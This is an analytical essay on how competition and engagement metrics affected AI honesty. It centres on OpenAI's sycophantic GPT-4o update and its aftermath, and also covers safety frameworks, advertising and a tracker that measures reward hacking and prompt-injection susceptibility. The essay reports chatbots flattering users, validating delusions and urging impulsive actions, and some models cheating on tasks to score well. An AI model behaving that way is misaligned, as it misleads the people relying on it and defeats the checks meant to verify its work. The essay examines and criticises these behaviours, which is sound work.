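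Tracking ChatGPT usage was controversial inside OpenAI when it began in early 2023, according to Nick Turley, who runs the product (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the *New York Times* investigation that reported this, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

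The April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One was the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison by 0.04 towards flattery. The frank answer still wins with any one or two of the changes, but the flattering answer wins by 0.02 with all three. Engineers who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

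OpenAI then tried several versions on a small number of users. The users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of HH were also more likely to come back daily. HH generally did well on the company's standard tests of behaviour too, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. Fortune points out that OpenAI's written rules for its models already prohibited flattering people.

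The accounts differ on how clearly staff warned the company. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI acted on the good results from users rather than its testers' impressions.

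The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began withdrawing the update, which took about a day.

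In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

Withdrawing the update solved only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to its late March version, which it valued for gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI didn't introduce a new default model until August.

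Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Journalists can't tell how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway, but the cases do show that the harm wasn't confined to the four days when the sycophantic ChatGPT update was live.

### The code red memo

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. Many users found it cold. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 but restored the older model within 24 hours, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*.

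In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. These details come from four employees who could read the company's Slack.

Google was gaining ground on OpenAI. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* cites Google's figures, which show monthly users of its Gemini chatbot rising from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. In November, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on important tests. On 1 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". The company would concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other work, including advertising and shopping agents.

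In the memo, Altman asked for faster, more reliable answers and more personalisation. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that the chatbot was to be improved through "better use of user signals". Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows people two models' answers to the same prompt and ranks the models by which answers people choose.

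People involved in training also told the *Journal* that such signals had contributed a lot to GPT-4o. Extracts from the article posted by the blogger ziyunli describe a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method didn't improve much on OpenAI's tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because GPT-4o was so popular.

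OpenAI published neither the October message nor the December memo. The *Journal* obtained the memo and made public its remark about user signals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms the memo's existence and main purpose, citing unnamed people who knew about it. A leak shows what a company's leaders asked for, but usually not what the engineers then did.

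The request can also be read charitably. As OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored it would miss mistakes. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of these signals and could now benefit from them. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

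A company that treats return visits as evidence of usefulness will also count heavy users who are doing badly as successes. In 2024, OpenAI and researchers at MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and surveyed more than 4,000 other users. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

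There is no good evidence that the code red made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that same month, and in the later experiments on conspiracy theories it was the only one of four leading models that mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. OpenAI had probably finished most of the model's training before Altman wrote the memo, so this result is weak evidence about the memo's effects. But it does suggest that a company under intense pressure for months can still produce a model that resists some kinds of falsehood.

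OpenAI also found ways to meet the demand for warmth without necessarily making its chatbot agree with everybody. As it prepared to shut down GPT-4o in February 2026, some users begged Altman to keep it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had taken such users' preferences into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly tone and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. These settings don't guarantee that a model trained to sound warm will avoid giving false verdicts.

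### When the pressure ran the other way

Competition and publicity have also pushed companies towards honesty. OpenAI's internal checks let the April update through, but users' anger forced the company to withdraw it within days. In 2026, while some frustrated users were urging others to quit ChatGPT, OpenAI cut back on "teaser-style phrasing", which hints at more to come, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*.

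Anthropic found that Claude had been sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, and looked for what triggered this. It found that users often criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. It then wrote artificial conversations with the same patterns. Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic used the results in training Claude Opus 4.7.

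Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on real conversations, shared with users' consent, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave Opus 4.7 the first part of each conversation and presented the sycophantic replies as the model's own. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so this made it harder to avoid sycophancy. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too.

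The test used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that the everyday rate fell from 25% to 12.5%. Claude also did the grading. And Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many other things changed between the two models. Still, without pressure from a scandal, the company found a fault in its product, published the figure and worked to reduce it. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from customers who pay by use, many of them programmers, so it may have had less to lose than OpenAI by making Claude less agreeable.

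Rivals can also check one another. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Claude models were more cautious than GPT-4o about helping with dangerous requests, but that both were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions. Anthropic later cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Both companies said this had nothing to do with the tests.

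We can't tell from cases like these how often competition damages a model's honesty, because there are only a few of them and people know about them only because something drew attention. GPT-4o's sycophantic April update became a scandal in a weekend, but the sycophantic March update stayed in use for about a month before Altman publicly acknowledged the fault. A slightly milder version might never have made the news. Good decisions can also go unnoticed, because a company that rejects a flattering model has no reason to announce it. Finding the true rate would require the test results for every update, including the ones nobody complained about.

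### Advertising

Altman once called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. But by late 2025 OpenAI was considering advertisements in ChatGPT to earn money from people who don't pay. One option was to choose a person's advertisements using what ChatGPT remembers about them, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had hired so many people from Meta, the owner of Facebook, that it asked staff in an internal survey whether it was becoming too much like Meta.

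The code red delayed these plans, so competition for users briefly kept advertisements out of ChatGPT. They arrived a few weeks later. When OpenAI announced them in January 2026, it promised that advertisers wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers or see people's conversations, and that no advertisements would appear next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Anthropic announced soon afterwards that Claude would stay free of advertising.

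OpenAI's limits address the most obvious danger, that a drug company could pay for a favourable answer about its drug, but they leave another incentive in place. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $20 whether they hold ten conversations or a hundred, and the hundred cost the company more to run. A free user who sees advertisements brings in more money with each extra conversation. Advertising therefore gives a company a stronger reason to want long and frequent conversations, even if no advertiser influences an answer.

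Outsiders could test the promise about answers with the method Princeton's researchers used around the 2026 elections, by asking ChatGPT identical questions from accounts that show advertisements and accounts that don't. It would be much harder to find out whether advertising had changed what OpenAI rewards in training, because every account would then get the changed model.

### How OpenAI's safety framework treats persuasion

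The largest AI companies publish which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework. The first version listed persuasion among the dangers to measure before a release and set four levels of risk. The highest level, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's recent models had already reached the second level, "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

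The second version, dated 15 April 2025, removed persuasion from the list. (The sycophantic update came out ten days later, but nothing connects the two decisions.) OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for a danger to qualify:

1. Somebody can describe a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
2. Tests can measure the relevant ability.
3. The harm is severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
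4. The harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it to the same extent with older tools.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these conditions and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. The company said it would rely on its rules for models, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of organised influence operations. The blogger behind thezvi found this reasoning unconvincing, and reports that when OpenAI's model o3 evaluated the change, it recommended putting persuasion back at least among the dangers OpenAI studies.

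OpenAI can defend dropping persuasion under its own definition. The experiments on persuasion found shifts of around ten points in people's opinions, much of which faded within months, and nobody has traced thousands of deaths to them. But the definition excludes almost any gradual harm to what a society believes. A chatbot could make millions of people slightly more certain of their mistakes without causing a sudden disaster or doing much damage in any single conversation. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September, so competition didn't force every company to drop the subject.

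OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories of risk, beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It sets out levels of danger, with examples, for every category except manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for a foreign government's network of fake accounts, which leaves traces in how people use the model, but it doesn't help with ordinary flattery, which nobody organises.

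### What happens if a rival is less careful

If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to weaken its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the release happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

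OpenAI's reason is that its own precautions achieve less once someone else has made the same danger available. If anyone can download a model that helps to make a weapon, OpenAI's restrictions on its own model stop very few people from getting that help. The last condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. Suppose we could score safeguards out of ten, and OpenAI has 8, most of its rivals have 6 and one has 2. If the company with 2 triggers the clause, OpenAI may go down to 3 and still be more protective than that company. The least careful company therefore helps determine how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards.

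*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, like OpenAI, indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add to the risk from competitors' models. GovAI thinks measuring added risk is often appropriate. Considering added risk doesn't commit a company to weakening its safeguards, and the conditions in OpenAI's clause are specific to OpenAI.

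When every company judges its model by how much risk it adds to what is already available, the results can be misleading. If five companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report that it added only a little risk, but the fifth model may still be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The second version, from October 2024, said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, an executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company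 blamed "heightened competition" and also mentioned the lack of effective regulation. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies instead on a published safety plan, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The models of technology races give Anthropic's reason some support, since in them a pause by one company achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company. Dario Amodei's call, seven months later, for a coordinated slowdown is consistent with that view. But a promise that a company can withdraw protects people least when competition is fierce, which is when they most need protection. Such a promise also weakens the argument that a careful company will keep its standards while it is among the leaders in AI development.

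AI companies could improve their safety policies a lot by copying one another. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks against established risk-management practice. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. If good practice spread quickly from the leaders, as the Race to the Top idea predicts, the typical company would score much closer to 54%.

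All of these clauses concern disasters such as engineered diseases and large cyberattacks, so a company could follow its framework and still train its chatbot to tell people what they want to hear.

### What could make accuracy pay

Companies compete over public rankings, and the effect of a ranking depends on what it measures. Voters on LM Arena have tended to favour responses that agree with the user, even in some cases where the user was wrong, so a company trying to top that ranking has a reason to make its model more agreeable.

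On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI, launched a ranking with different aims. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker runs 17 sets of tests on AI agents. One measures *reward hacking*, which means finding a way to score well without doing the task. Another measures *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. These are some of the lowest and highest rates, as given in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

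| Test | Low rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks, in 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Falling for hidden instructions | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

Google has a model at the bottom of one test and two at the top of the other, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. The differences are also far too large to be an unavoidable result of competition, since all these companies face the same competition. Even the lowest rates add up. An agent that took 0.8% of its chances to cheat, and had ten chances a day, would cheat about once every twelve days.

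According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. Flattery arises similarly when the check is a user's approval. But cheating on a programming task and taking a user's side against their sister are different products of training, so a low score for cheating doesn't guarantee a low score for flattery. The tests closest to everyday advice cover manipulative design ("dark patterns"), ideological bias and human-AI interaction.

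Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. Businesses that choose models for automated work have good reason to consult it, but a person who wants advice about a divorce probably won't unless journalists or app stores show them the results. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 of the sets of tests with Nvidia, whose model came last on hidden instructions, so the partnership evidently didn't secure a good score. Companies may still learn to do well on any public test without behaving better elsewhere.

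Laws on advanced AI mostly deal with severe incidents. The California law behind OpenAI's 2026 document covers catastrophes, which the document defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and New York's will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A chatbot that encourages thousands of people to quit their jobs on a whim would fall far below these thresholds.

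The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, has the same focus. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google, Meta, China and the United States hadn't signed.

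European rules go a little further because they cover manipulation. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft code of practice made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, according to Fortune (2025). The adopted code seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI's compliance document includes the category the company had removed from its own framework a year earlier. But the document defines that category mainly as organised campaigns, such as election interference, so it still mostly excludes private advice.

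Consumer law is the best candidate for regulating the everyday advice that chatbots give. It covers ordinary products, applies even when there has been no disaster, and forbids companies to deceive their customers. If a company advertised its chatbot as honest while its own tests showed that it flattered people, a regulator could argue that the advertising was deceptive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the GPT-4o update as a reason to consider more oversight of sycophancy. The families suing OpenAI over deaths rely on a different kind of claim, and their cases are the most serious. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of apologising to a friend could hardly prove how that had harmed them.

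Unlike these users, a regulator can demand documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents and safeguards, as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. If the agency also asked for A/B test results, it could see how often a company had chosen the version users liked over the version its testers trusted.
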